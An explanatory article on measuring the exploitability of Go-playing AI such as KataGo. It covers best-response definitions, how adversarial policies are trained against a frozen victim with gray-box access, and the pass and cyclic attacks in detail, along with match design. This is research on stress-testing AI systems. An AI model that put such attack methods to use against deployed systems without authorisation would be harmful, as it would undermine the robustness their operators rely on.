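# Measuring how exploitable a game-playing AI is: adversarial matches, game length and search budgets

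## What does it mean to measure how exploitable a game-playing program is?

In game theory, a player's exploitability is how much it stands to lose to the opponent best suited to beat it. Playing strength is measured by results against ordinary opponents, so a strong player can still be highly exploitable, as has happened in the board game Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program built solely to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program then open to the public. The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players when it runs at 4,096 steps of search per move, yet at that setting it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. The program that beat it is a poor Go player. After a month and more than 2,300 games on the public server KGS, it was ranked about 17 kyu, a novice's rank. One of the researchers, also a novice,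 beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another.

In this experiment, KataGo was the *victim*, the fixed program under test, and its opponent was the *adversary*. A follow-up study, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), named the pair base-victim (a KataGo network from June 2022) and base-adversary.

KataGo is strong in ordinary play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one in July 2026, as 강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. But Shin lost the first game badly and won the second with a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, while KataGo had only 20 seconds a move, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). By contrast, a Go expert among Wang's co-authors learned base-adversary's trick from its game records and beat a KataGo-based bot on KGS after giving the bot a nine-stone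 head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. The trick has since reached professionals. The Chinese champion Ke Jie said on a livestream in August 2026 that one can beat the top programs by playing dumb, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026).

Measuring how exploitable a program is first requires a definition of exploitability. The measurement must then specify the program, the amount of search, the number of games and the rules, all of which Ke's remark leaves out.

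### Best responses and exploitability

Go is a two-player zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) explains that its rules are deterministic and that the only reward is a win or a loss at the end. A *policy* for such a game gives a probability to each legal move in every situation a player can meet. A neural network with fixed weights, a fixed amount of search and fixed settings amounts to a policy. Doubling the search produces, strictly speaking, a different policy with its own exploitability.

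Every finite game of this kind has a *value*, the average payoff that each side can secure whatever the other does; the result goes back to John von Neumann in 1928. A *best response* to a policy π is a policy that scores as high as possible against π. Write u(σ, π) for the average payoff of a challenger σ who plays against π, and v for the challenger's payoff when both sides play optimally. Then

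exploitability(π) = max over σ of u(σ, π) − v

which is the best-response payoff minus the game value. If π is optimal, no challenger gets more than v out of it and the exploitability is zero.

In rock-paper-scissors, if a win counts +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the value of the game is 0. Suppose a player throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A challenger who always throws paper wins half the rounds, draws a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average of +0.25. Always throwing rock averages 0, and always throwing scissors averages −0.25. No mix of the three can average more than the best one alone, so always throwing paper is a best response, and the player's exploitability is 0.25.

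The paper-only challenger loses every round to scissors, so its exploitability is 1, four times that of the player it was chosen to beat. An adversary can therefore be weak overall and still beat a strong player, as the 17-kyu adversary beats KataGo. Exploitability measures how much a player can lose, so a player with low exploitability won't necessarily win much against weak opponents. For example, a player who throws each hand a third of the time has exploitability 0 but only breaks even against the rock-lover.

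In Go the two colours are unequal, because Black moves first, and a balanced match therefore gives each side Black in half the games. Count a win as 1 and a loss as 0. Over a balanced match two optimal players score one half each on average, whichever colour has the advantage, and the formula becomes

exploitability = w* − 1/2

where w* is the win rate of a best response. The scale runs from 0 to 1/2. It cannot go below 0, since a policy can always win half its games against itself, as Tseng and colleagues note. On this scale, and leaving sampling error aside, base-adversary's 97.3% puts base-victim at 0.473 or more. Conventions vary, and a reader has to check which one an author uses: *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, takes the attacker's success rate itself as the exploitability, so that a player whom nobody beats more than half the time would score 0.5 instead of 0.

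Under this definition, a strong chess program that loses to one very clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns, the maximum, as Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability*. Go works the same way. When the rules exclude draws, one colour wins under perfect play. If a program never varies its moves and an opponent can lead it into a mistake when it plays that colour, a best response wins every game with both colours. Otherwise, the program's exploitability is 0. Programs that choose moves partly at random can fall in between. Perfect Go is out of computational reach, and Wang and colleagues take it as given that KataGo has weak spots somewhere. They did not know how hard these would be to find, so they report the adversary's win rate together with the computing it needed in training and in play.

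### Why an attack gives a lower bound and nothing more

Nobody can calculate w* for Go, because finding an exact best response requires going through the whole tree of possible games. This is feasible only for small games such as simplified poker, and Go has around 10^172 possible positions. Experimenters instead test particular adversaries, which gives them a lower bound. A best response does at least as well as any adversary, so if adversary *a* wins a share w(a) of its games, then w* is at least w(a), and the exploitability is at least w(a) − 1/2.

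A failed attack doesn't support that inference. An adversary that wins 5% of its games gives a lower bound of −0.45 on exploitability, which is weaker than the bound of zero that already holds for every policy. Someone who tried only scissors against the player who favors rock would lose an average of a quarter of a point per round and learn nothing about how well paper would do.

An experimenter can tell how far short the bound falls only when the exact exploitability is known. Timbers and colleagues tested two attack methods on a simplified two-player Texas hold'em against deliberately silly opponents, whose exploitability they could work out by hand. Against a player who always calls, their own method, which learns its attack by training, found 69% of the possible winnings (1.61 of 2.33 big blinds per game). The older method, a shallow search with a hand-written poker rule, found 99%.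 Against a player who acts at random, the learned attack found 99% and the older method 65%. Both methods are sensible, but each missed about a third of a glaring weakness that the other found almost entirely. An experimenter with only one of the methods and no exact answer would have had no sign of the shortfall.

Wang's team first trained an adversary that beat KataGo by getting it to end games too early. They then blocked the trick with a few lines of code, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games of the rematch. The patched KataGo would have looked safe if the team had stopped there, but they trained a new adversary against it. This one, called base-adversary, won 95.7% of 1,052 games against the patched program at 4,096 steps of search.

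The same caution applies to comparisons between programs. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, 2026) studied two programs for the card game *Legends of Code and Magic* that are about equal head to head. After the same number of rounds of training, an attacker won 90% of its games against the reigning champion program, which does not search, and 62% against the challenger, which does. These win rates give bounds of 0.40 and 0.12, though the challenger's settings differed somewhat between the two kinds of match. The challenger may well be the sounder player, but the figures are equally compatible with an attacker that had more trouble learning against a searching opponent. The comparison does show that an even score between two programs is a poor guide to how each fares against an opponent trained to beat it.

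### Go, KataGo and the visit

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points directly beside the group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and takes its stones off the board. No move may repeat an earlier board position. A player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under Tromp-Taylor rules, the usual choice for computer matches, each side scores one point for each of its stones on the board and one for each empty point that only its own stones enclose. White also receives *komi*, extra points to compensate for moving second. Wang's team set komi at 6.5 points, and the half point makes draws impossible.

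Base-adversary wins by capture, using the *cyclic attack*. It builds a small group that the victim surrounds with a ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. Human players can easily see the danger by counting the ring's liberties. KataGo typically rates its winning chances above 99% for most of the game, and its estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

That estimate comes from KataGo's neural network, which has two outputs that matter for play. Given a position, the *policy* output assigns a probability to each possible next move, and the *value* output estimates the chance of winning. (The policy output alone, with no search, is one possible policy in the game-theoretic sense; the network together with its search is another.) KataGo normally combines the two outputs through *Monte Carlo tree search*, or MCTS, which grows a tree of possible continuations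 one step at a time. Each step is a *visit*. It starts at the current position and walks down the tree, at each of KataGo's own turns taking the move with the highest

V + α · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here V is the average value estimate so far for positions reached through that move, P is the probability the policy output gives the move, n is the number of visits to the move so far, N is the total number of visits to all the moves from that position, and α is a constant. At the opponent's turns, the walk takes the move that looks worst for KataGo, with the same allowance for moves it has hardly tried. When the walk reaches a position that isn't yet in the tree, the network evaluates it and the search updates the averages along the path. After the last visit, KataGo picks its move at random, strongly favouring the moves with the most visits.

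The network's initial estimates affect how many visits a search needs before it tries a move, as an example with invented numbers shows. Let α be 1, and suppose one move has a policy probability of 90% and an average value of 0.60. A rival move has a policy probability of 1% and, until it is tried, a presumed value of 0.50. The search will first try the rival after about 250 visits. If the rival's policy probability is 0.1% instead, the wait grows to nearly 12,000 visits, so a search of 4,096 visits never tries the move and cannot correct the network's low estimate of it.

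Visits per move are the standard measure of a program's search budget, and one visit means no search at all: KataGo plays straight from the policy output. To put such settings on a common scale, researchers convert win rates into Elo differences. A player who wins a share p of games against another stands

400 × log10( p / (1 − p) )

A 60% win rate corresponds to a rating 70 Elo points higher than the opponent's, and a 97.3% win rate to one 623 points higher. Wang and colleagues used chains of such differences to compare base-victim with human players. They started from ELF OpenGo, a program that had won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals. They estimate that base-victim rates around 2,740 without search, the level of a weak professional, and around 4,500 with 512 visits, when the best human stood at 3,845. They estimate that it overtakes all humans at about 128 visits.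 These figures are extrapolations, and they assume that Elo differences add up from one opponent to the next. Base-adversary violates that assumption, because adding its 623 points to the victim's rating would put it above 5,000, yet it ranks at 17 kyu on KGS.

### What the adversary may do

Measured exploitability also depends on what the attacker is allowed to do, which security researchers call the *threat model*. Wang's team took its threat model from earlier work on simulated robots by Adam Gleave and others, and Tseng and colleagues used the same one.

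The adversary plays as an ordinary player and makes only legal moves, so it cannot tamper with the board. Other researchers had shown that adding two well-chosen moves to the board can make KataGo play badly when it searches fewer than 50 visits. Wang's team object that an attacker who can force an opponent's moves could win more easily, for example by making it resign.

The victim's weights and settings stay the same in every game, so it doesn't learn from losing. Most people run KataGo this way, as a downloaded file. Freezing the victim also makes the search for an adversary tractable. Timbers and colleagues observe that once one player's policy is fixed, the game becomes a single-player problem, and standard reinforcement learning can look for the best response.

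Finally, the attacker may give the victim's network any position and read its outputs, but may not see its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of the program has this *gray-box* access. An attacker with the weights could copy the victim and win half the games without any training. Base-adversary also uses gray-box access during play, to predict the victim's replies in its own search. When it played two programs it had never trained against, its search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of theirs. It won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against ELF OpenGo.

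None of these conditions stops an attacker from winning by being the better player. A copy of KataGo trained for longer than the victim would also have a high win rate, and it would meet the bare definition. Wang's team wanted evidence of a specific weakness, so they tracked how much computation they used and checked that ordinary players who lose to KataGo can beat the adversary.

### Choices that change the number

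After settling the definition and the threat model, the experimenter still has to make several decisions, each of which can greatly change the win rate. The choice of adversary matters most, as the patched KataGo showed.

Measured exploitability also depends on match settings such as colour. One of Wang's scripted attacks, which plays random legal moves around the edge of the board, won 45% of its games as White against base-victim playing without search. But the scripted attacks won mostly because of komi and almost never won as Black, so a match played with only one colour would have badly misstated the threat.

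The rule for ending a game can determine who wins. One adversary beat KataGo (base-victim, without search) in 99.9% of games by luring it into passing early, while it was behind under Tromp-Taylor scoring. Human players would first have agreed which stones were dead and removed them, and KataGo might well have won. Wang's team reply that KataGo was trained under Tromp-Taylor rules and configured to play by them.

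The number of games limits how precisely a win rate can be measured. The 97.3% figure comes from 1,000 games. At ten million visits per move, a single move can take over an hour on good home hardware. Wang's team played 50 games at that setting, and base-adversary won 72% of them.

Those two figures also differ in the victim's search budget, while the adversary's was 600 visits per move in both cases. How the two budgets should compare depends on how exploitability is defined. In their strictest measure, Tseng and colleagues allow the adversary no more computation per move than the victim and ask how much training the adversary needs to reach a given win rate.

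## How is the adversary found?

An adversary's win rate gives only a lower bound on exploitability, so a weak adversary can lead us to underestimate how exploitable an AI is. Wang and colleagues developed base-adversary's strategy through a training run adapted from KataGo's own, rather than writing it by hand. They learned only afterwards that KataGo misjudges ring-shaped groups.

### Training against a frozen victim

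KataGo learned Go by *self-play*. It played games against itself, and training then adjusted its network to move the policy output towards the tree search's choices and the value output towards the actual results of the games. Because the search usually picks better moves than the policy output alone, each round trains the network to match slightly stronger play.

Wang's team kept this procedure and changed the opponent. In *victim-play*, the adversary trains by playing against a frozen copy of the victim, KataGo, and learns only from positions where it is to move. Training on the victim's turns as well would teach the adversary to imitate KataGo rather than beat it.

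The adversary's network starts with random weights because the threat model rules out copying the victim's. The team also expected a random start to encourage exploration, whereas a copy of KataGo might just become a stronger Go player. The adversary's network has 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in base-victim's, and needs about 1/48 of the computation to evaluate a position.

A random network loses almost every game to a strong opponent, so it can learn little from the results about which moves were better. KataGo's design helps because its network has extra outputs used only in training, including one that predicts which player will own each point of the board. The adversary can therefore learn something about Go even from lost games.

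The adversary also gets help from a *curriculum*, a series of increasingly strong opponents. The networks saved throughout KataGo's training, called *checkpoints*, are public. The run that produced base-adversary began against checkpoint 39 playing without search. This early network was no bigger than the adversary's own. Each time its win rate passed 50%, the adversary moved on to a later checkpoint, and after ten of these it reached base-victim.

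From then on the network stayed the same and its search budget grew from no search to 2 visits, then 4, 8 and so on up to 131,072. Once base-victim had 2 visits, the adversary had to win 75% of its games before moving to the next stage. There were 28 stages in all.

The last stages took the most computation, since a game's computation rises in proportion to the victim's visits. The whole run took about 2,223 V100 GPU-days, or 14% of what the team estimates went into base-victim. But it took only about a million games, less than 2% of the number KataGo had trained on.

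### Searching with a model of the victim

The adversary also searches before each move, normally for 600 visits. Ordinary MCTS would serve it badly, because at the opponent's turns it favours the reply that looks worst for the searching player, and a trap looks pointless if the opponent always finds the way out. *Adversarial MCTS*, or A-MCTS, uses the victim's network to predict what the victim will actually play. A single visit goes like this:

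1. Where it is the adversary's turn, the walk down the tree chooses a move by the same formula as KataGo's own search, but the probability P now comes from the adversary's policy output.
2. Where it is the victim's turn, A-MCTS gives the position to the victim's network and draws a move at random from its policy output. A move to which the network gives a probability of 70% comes up in 70% of such draws.
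3. When the walk reaches a new position, A-MCTS adds it to the tree and updates the averages, as ordinary MCTS does.

A-MCTS also counts positions differently. In the formula, the average value V and the visit counts n and N include only positions where the adversary is to move or the game is over. Unfinished positions where the victim is to move have weight zero because they serve only to supply the victim's reply. After the last visit, the adversary uses these counts to pick its move as KataGo does.

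Predicting the victim's moves can change which move the adversary chooses, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the adversary can set a trap that gives it a 90% chance of winning if the victim overlooks it and 5% if the victim defends, or play a safe move that gives it 20% either way. Ordinary MCTS assumes a good defence, so its estimate for the trap falls towards 5% and it plays the safe move. If the victim's policy output gives a total probability of 95% to moves that overlook the trap, A-MCTS values the trap at 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 86%, and sets it.

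The prediction in step 2 assumes that the victim plays without search. This *sampling* version, A-MCTS-S, takes little compute, and Wang's team used it to train both of their adversaries. It is close to exact when the victim does play without search. (A variant, A-MCTS-S++, also averages the policy output over rotated and reflected boards, as KataGo does, but simulating the victim then takes up to eight times as much compute.) Against a victim that searches, A-MCTS-S tends to underestimate the defence. In the example, a search might well find the defence that the policy output neglects, and the trap would fail.

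The *recursive* version, A-MCTS-R, runs a new MCTS search for the victim at every position in the tree where the victim is to move. If this search uses the victim's own settings, it models the victim perfectly, apart from the randomness in the victim's search. But it multiplies the adversary's computation by the victim's number of visits, which makes it impractical against a victim that uses thousands of visits.

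Simulating only some of the victim's visits can help. The team took five positions in which base-adversary was winning against a victim with a million visits but made a losing move. Simulating 10 of the victim's visits was enough to find the right move in two of the positions, and simulating 100 was enough in three.

### The pass attack and its patch

The first training run used only victims without search. It started from a checkpoint about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training and took 20.4 GPU-days. The resulting *pass-adversary* won 1,047 of 1,048 games against base-victim without search.

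The pass-adversary claims one corner of the board and scatters a few weak stones across the rest, which it leaves to KataGo. KataGo could easily capture most of these stones, but it passes instead. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. Under Tromp-Taylor scoring, the adversary gets its corner, while its scattered stones prevent the empty points around them from counting for KataGo.

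In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times, and won the three games in which it didn't pass. After its last move, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and its winning margin at 135 points on average, though it was one move away from losing by an average of 86 points.

*Pass attack*, a page on the project's website, explains that the team built a defence so that later adversaries wouldn't get stuck on this trick. A group is *pass-alive* if the opponent could never capture it, even if its owner passed at every turn. The patched program may not play inside territory secured by its pass-alive groups, where it could fill in its own liberties, and it may pass only when it has no legal moves elsewhere. The patch hardly affects ordinary strength. The patched base-victim won 456 of 1,000 games against the original without search, and 461 of 1,000 when both had 2,048 visits.

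The patch stopped the pass-adversary completely, but it also created a new weakness. Go has standoffs, called *seki*, in which whoever moves first loses stones, so both players should leave them alone. A program that is forbidden to pass may have no moves left except into a seki. In one position shown by Wang and colleagues, the original KataGo passes as Black and wins by 8.5 points, while the patched version has to play into the seki and loses by 25.5.

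The team started one adversary from an early KataGo checkpoint instead of random weights, and it learned to set up such standoffs. It consistently beat the patched program but lost to the original, so its win rate measured a flaw in the patch. Base-adversary had also trained against the patched program, so the team tested it against the original too. It won all 1,000 games without search, in addition to the 97.3% at 4,096 visits.

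### The cyclic attack, move by move

A Go expert on Wang's team analysed a typical win in detail. Base-adversary played White, and the patched base-victim played Black with 1,600 visits per move.

White's opening is poor. Before move 10, KataGo, playing Black, already estimates its winning chances at above 90%, and a strong human in its place would also be well ahead. At move 20 White starts to build a small group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards this group is dead, meaning Black could capture it whenever necessary. Elsewhere White mostly plays close to the edge and lets Black take the centre. The expert suspects that this helps White later, because Black judges the area safe enough to ignore several white moves there.

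Black surrounds the small white group with stones that join into a ring. At move 74 White begins to surround the ring from outside, using the supposedly dead stones inside it as part of the trap. Every white stone next to the ring, inside or outside, takes away a liberty. White needs more than 100 further moves to complete the encirclement, and all that time Black has simple ways out, such as capturing the small group inside to open up space for the ring. The expert thinks that even someone who had played for only a few months might find a saving move.

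Black plays elsewhere. White's move 189 closes the last way out, and Black can no longer save the ring. The game continues for another 109 moves, but Black cannot make up the loss.

When the attack works, the adversary usually wins by a huge margin. *Cyclic attack*, another page on the project's website, lists ten games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. Base-adversary won eight of them, seven by more than 100 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5 points.

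David Wu, who created KataGo, thinks the cause may be that the network counts the liberties of a ring-shaped group several times and so judges the group to be very safe. The network passes information from point to neighbouring point, and in a ring that information may keep going round. An experiment by Wang and colleagues fits this idea. They took a position from a real game and changed the colour of a single stone, which broke the ring. The change shifted the score by at most one point and did not affect any group's safety or the best next moves, but many KataGo checkpoints judged the two positions very differently.

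The expert also looked at ten games that base-adversary lost. In all ten, base-adversary had formed a ring or a ring with one stone missing. In six, KataGo broke through the encirclement, often with moves it might have played anyway to finish a won game. In the other four, base-adversary could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn but let it escape. Some of these mistakes came from the search, which predicted the victim's replies as if the victim did not search, and so did not prioritize the capture.

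### Scripted attacks as a control

A trained adversary's high win rate doesn't show that training was necessary, because KataGo might lose to any strange play. To check, Wang's team wrote four simple attacks. *Edge* plays random legal moves as close to the edge of the board as it can, *Spiral* fills the same area in a fixed counterclockwise order, *Random* plays any legal move, and *Mirror* reflects the opponent's last move across the diagonal of the board. All four pass when the victim has passed and a second pass would win the game.

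The best result any of the four achieved against base-victim was Edge's 45% win rate as White when the victim played without search. None worked well once the victim had at least 4 visits. Against the patched program, they failed even when it played without search, except that Mirror won very occasionally. Base-adversary won all 1,048 of its games against the patched program without search, so it must have learned more than how to play oddly.

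The control result is different for an older network, checkpoint 127, where the pass-adversary's curriculum began. Without search, this network lost every game to Edge and to Random. A trained adversary's perfect score against it would therefore have shown little about how hard the network's weaknesses are to find.

Random play serves as a baseline in other attacks too. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tests models that generate game moves one after another. It compares an attacker that picks the legal move most likely to make the model reply illegally with one that picks legal moves at random.

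### Plateaus, jumps and starting points

Base-adversary didn't improve steadily. Tseng and colleagues report that the first checkpoint that could beat base-victim without search came at 164 GPU-days. At about that stage, base-adversary won with a different attack. It lured KataGo into building a large group with few liberties and surrounded the group with stones that KataGo could capture immediately. KataGo then overlooked that its own group was about to run out of liberties. This attack won almost no games when the patched program had 4,096 visits.

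The cyclic attack replaced the earlier one soon afterwards, but for a long time it also failed against a victim with that much search. The early traps closed only a move or two before the capture, so a search could detect them in time. Later versions closed the trap more moves before the capture. After about 750 GPU-days, the adversary won 64.6% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits, and after about 1,206 it won 94%. The remaining 1,000 or so GPU-days added less than two percentage points.

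Adam Gleave, who managed the project, recalled in a comment on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) that the team had considered cancelling the run. They let it continue because some of their chips were idle, and the win rate jumped a few days later. If they had stopped, their attack would have failed even though the program was highly exploitable.

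The starting network also matters. Tseng's team started one adversary from the weights of base-victim, which should have given it a large advantage in skill. Its win rate against base-victim stayed flat for 50 million training steps. The team can't rule out that it would have improved eventually, but their other runs had all made visible progress by then.

In another experiment, the team attacked a KataGo network that they had hardened through nine rounds of training against successive adversaries. When the hardened network had 4,096 visits, a new adversary that started from the 164-day checkpoint won only 4% of its games, and one that started from the finished base-adversary won 5%. Both had stopped improving. Those two results alone would put the lower bound on the network's exploitability at that setting at zero. But a third adversary, which the team had trained further after each round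 of hardening, won 59%. It had far more training than the other two, so its starting point may not fully explain the difference.

A successful adversary may not be the strongest one that training could find. Tseng and colleagues used 1,098 GPU-days to adapt an existing adversary to KataGo's December 2023 network, and it won 27% of its games when that network had 65,536 visits. They then used 293 GPU-days to adapt the same starting adversary to the May 2024 network. This second adversary won 35% of its games against the December network, more than the first, which had been trained against versions of KataGo leading up to that network. Tseng and colleagues guess that the longer run happened to settle on a narrow form of the cyclic attack that was hard to improve.

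The curriculum can also slow training. In one run, the opponent's search budget jumped to 64 visits too soon, and the adversary won 3% of its games and showed no improvement. Progress resumed when the team restarted that opponent at 4 visits, and they estimate that starting low would have saved 420 GPU-days. In later runs they raised the threshold from 75% to 90% for opponents with many visits, because games against those opponents are slow and it is more efficient to learn more from faster games first.

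They also found large gaps between win rates in training and in test matches. KataGo's default settings for training differ from those for match play, so some adversaries had trained against a slightly different opponent from the one they faced in matches. The team moved the victim's training settings closer to the match settings.

### Search methods from 2025 and 2026

A single training run can get stuck, so one remedy is to repeat it. *NashDreamer* (2026), a study of two-player zero-sum games with hidden information, trains ten attackers against each program from different random starts and reports the most successful attacker's result. This is more informative than an average because each result is a lower bound on the program's exploitability, and the highest is closest to the true value.

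The same study counts a search as too short if the best attacker it finds scores less against the program than a copy of the program does. In a balanced Go match, that threshold is 50%. Ten runs are practical in that study because each takes only 3,000 training steps. Training one base-adversary takes 2,223 GPU-days, so training ten would take more compute than the team estimates was used to train base-victim.

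In some games the attacker needs no training. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) uses a search that looks a limited number of moves ahead in games with hidden information. If the opponent's strategy is fixed throughout the search tree, its moves can be treated as chance events with known probabilities. The attacker can then find its best reply at each point in a single pass, working backwards from the end of the tree, whereas methods that let both sides adapt need repeated passes. The result is exact only for the tree searched, and a full game of Go is far too long to search this way.

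Other work changes the kind of attacker. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trains one poker player against a collection of flawed opponents and lets it read the record of earlier hands, so it can adjust to an opponent during a session. It also tests the player on opponents it never met in training, and with the record hidden, to check that its gains come from reading the opponent. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses large language models to generate strategies as program code. People could inspect an attack written this way, whereas it took a Go expert to work out what base-adversary was doing.

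Attacks outside zero-sum games need an extra safeguard, because an adversary can lower the victim's score by ruining the game for both players. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports that in a coin-collecting game, a standard adversary reduced every victim's reward to zero by refusing to collect coins. The paper's method searches for adversaries that don't sabotage themselves. The problem doesn't arise in Go, which is a zero-sum game.

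Researchers can also search for situations in which a program fails, instead of opponents that beat it. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which does this and, unlike Wang and colleagues' method, needs no training. Wang's team built one such situation by hand, a Go position that Black can always win by answering each threat in an obvious way. When KataGo played it out against itself, Black lost 40% of the time. But the position counts towards exploitability only if an adversary can reach it by legal moves from an empty board, and KataGo might never allow that.

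## How should the matches be set up and paired?

An adversary's win rate depends on the two players, the opening, the rules, which side plays Black and dozens of program settings. A *paired comparison* isolates one of these factors. The experimenter plays matched games that differ only in that factor, so any difference in the results beyond chance must come from it.

Two kinds of paired games are useful for measuring exploitability. In a *colour-swapped pair*, the adversary and the victim play two games from the same opening and swap colours for the second. In a *shared-opening pair*, the adversary plays both games with the same colour and opening but against different victims, which may be different programs or the same program with different search budgets.

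### Swapping colours

Playing each opening twice with the colours swapped cancels any advantage that the opening or the komi gives to one colour. Suppose an adversary would win 60% of its games from a neutral start, and an opening raises Black's win rate by 15 percentage points. The adversary then wins 75% as Black and 45% as White, which still averages 60%. The cancellation is exact only if the opening helps one colour as much as it hurts the other. This fails when the adversary's win rate is near 0% or 100%, because the rate can then move much further in one direction than in the other.

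An attack's win rate can depend heavily on which colour it plays. The scripted attack Edge won 45% of its games as White against base-victim without search, mostly because of komi, but almost none as Black, so it would win about 22% of a balanced match. Wang and colleagues report that the pass-adversary won with both colours and often by more than 50 points, so no reasonable change of komi would have reversed those games.

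Since the average can hide a difference like Edge's, it is worth reporting the win rate for each colour as well.

### Komi and small boards

Games on small boards are short and take little compute, but on 7×7 and 8×8 boards, colour decides the result between strong players. When Base-victim played itself on these boards with 8,192 visits, Black won every game, even though Wang's team had raised komi to 8.5 points on 7×7 and 9.5 on 8×8, following an analysis by KataGo's creator, David Wu. A strong program plays almost perfectly on boards this small, so the same colour keeps winning.

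When the same colour always wins, a colour-swapped pair of games gives each player one win. Swapping cancels the colour advantage, but the resulting 50% win rate doesn't show whether either player has a weakness. Tseng and colleagues found that their adversaries won games on 7×7 and 8×8 boards, but these looked like ordinary games of Go that Black won, with none of the adversaries' usual tricks.

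Base-adversary won only on boards of 12×12 or larger, the sizes on which it builds its ring. Two of Tseng's adversaries began winning at 11×11, and another at 15×15. Smaller boards probably make defence easier, but these adversaries had also trained little on them. Only 1% of base-adversary's training games were on 7×7 boards and 1% on 8×8, against 35% on 19×19. A typing error also swapped the komi for 8×8 and 9×9 during training, so on 8×8 the adversary trained with a komi of 6.5 points but played its test games with 9.5.

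The underlying error can exist even on a board where the adversary never wins. Tseng's team built an 11×11 position containing a ring for ViT-victim, a Go program they had trained with a *vision transformer*, a different type of neural network from KataGo's. Black is winning in this position, but the program gave White an average 79.9% chance of winning over ten trials with 512 visits. When the team swapped one stone to break the ring, White's estimated chance fell to a correct 1.7%. They recommend boards of at least 13×13 when 19×19 takes too much compute.

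### Comparing two victims

Testing two programs from different openings can distort the comparison between them. Suppose an adversary wins 90% of its games against program A and 80% against program B from openings that suit its attack, and 30% and 20% from openings that don't. The gap is 10 points for either kind of opening. If each program plays 100 games from randomly chosen openings, and 60 of A's openings suit the attack but only 40 of B's do, the adversary's expected win rate is 66% against A and 44% against B, a gap of 22 points. If both programs play from the same 100 openings, the expected gap is 10 points regardless of how many suit the attack.

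Sharing openings also makes the measured gap less noisy. For the results A and B from one opening,

variance(A − B) = variance(A) + variance(B) − 2 × covariance(A, B)

and the covariance is positive if openings that favour the adversary against one program also favour it against the other. (The statistical test must then use the pairs instead of treating the two scores as independent.) An experimenter can combine the two kinds of pair by playing four games from each opening, with the adversary taking each colour against each victim.

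Shared openings don't remove an adversary's advantage against the victim it trained against. Wang's team trained one adversary against base-victim and another against checkpoint 127, an older and weaker KataGo network, then played each adversary against both networks at several search budgets. Each adversary did better against the network it had trained against, so the choice of adversary determined which network seemed easier to exploit. A fair comparison of two victims therefore needs an adversary trained against each.

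The adversary's search raises a similar problem because A-MCTS uses a particular network to predict the victim's replies. An evaluator who changes the victim must also decide whether to change that network. Base-adversary still predicted KataGo's moves when it played Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, so its low win rates against them reflect both an unfamiliar opponent and wrong predictions.

One program at two search budgets should make the simplest pair, since in principle only the number of visits changes, but large budgets often force another change. Base-adversary won 82% of 50 games against base-victim with a million visits per move and 72% of 50 with ten million. To finish the games in a reasonable time, Wang's team ran the smaller search on 10 parallel threads and the larger on 1,024. For a fixed number of visits, more threads tend to make KataGo weaker. Tseng and colleagues subtracted 126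 Elo points from their rating estimate for a 64-thread version of ViT-victim, citing KataGo's own benchmarks, which show a loss of about 2 points per thread for searches above 5,000 visits. The ten-million-visit victim thus had more search but also a larger handicap from threads. The fall from 82% to 72% is uncertain because there were few games, and it may also understate what the extra visits would do alone.

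Some comparisons need victims whose training is matched from the start. Tseng's team wanted to know whether convolutional networks, the type KataGo uses, were responsible for the cyclic weakness. Their transformer, ViT-victim, also differed from KataGo in training length and settings, so they trained a small convolutional network, control-victim, with the same settings as ViT-victim. Both proved vulnerable, but they were not equally strong, so the team also plotted each network's vulnerability against its playing strength during training. Control-victim became vulnerable to base-adversary at a lower strength, which suggests that transformers may be slightly harder to exploit than convolutional networks of the same strength.

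### Keeping the games different

If two players always choose the same move in the same position, they can play only two different games from an empty board, one for each way of assigning the colours. Each player's win rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and playing more than two games adds no information. Experimenters avoid this by letting the players choose moves partly at random or by starting the games from varied openings.

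KataGo has a *temperature* setting, τ, for random choice. After a search, it plays each move with a probability proportional to

(number of visits to the move)^(1/τ)

Tseng's team list a temperature of 0.50 for the early part of a game and 0.10 for later among the match settings. If the search gives 550 visits to one move and 450 to another, KataGo plays the first move 60% of the time at 0.50 and 88% of the time at 0.10. If the visits split 900 to 100, it plays the first move 99% of the time at 0.50 and practically always at 0.10. Games therefore branch mostly in the opening, and mostly where the search gives moves similar numbers of visits. Some variety also comes from KataGo randomly rotating and reflecting the board before its network evaluates a position, and from the random draws in A-MCTS.

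The victim should play at the temperature it has in normal use. A higher temperature adds randomness, so the victim sometimes plays moves that its search rated as worse. An adversary that wins by exploiting those moves has beaten a weaker player than the one people use.

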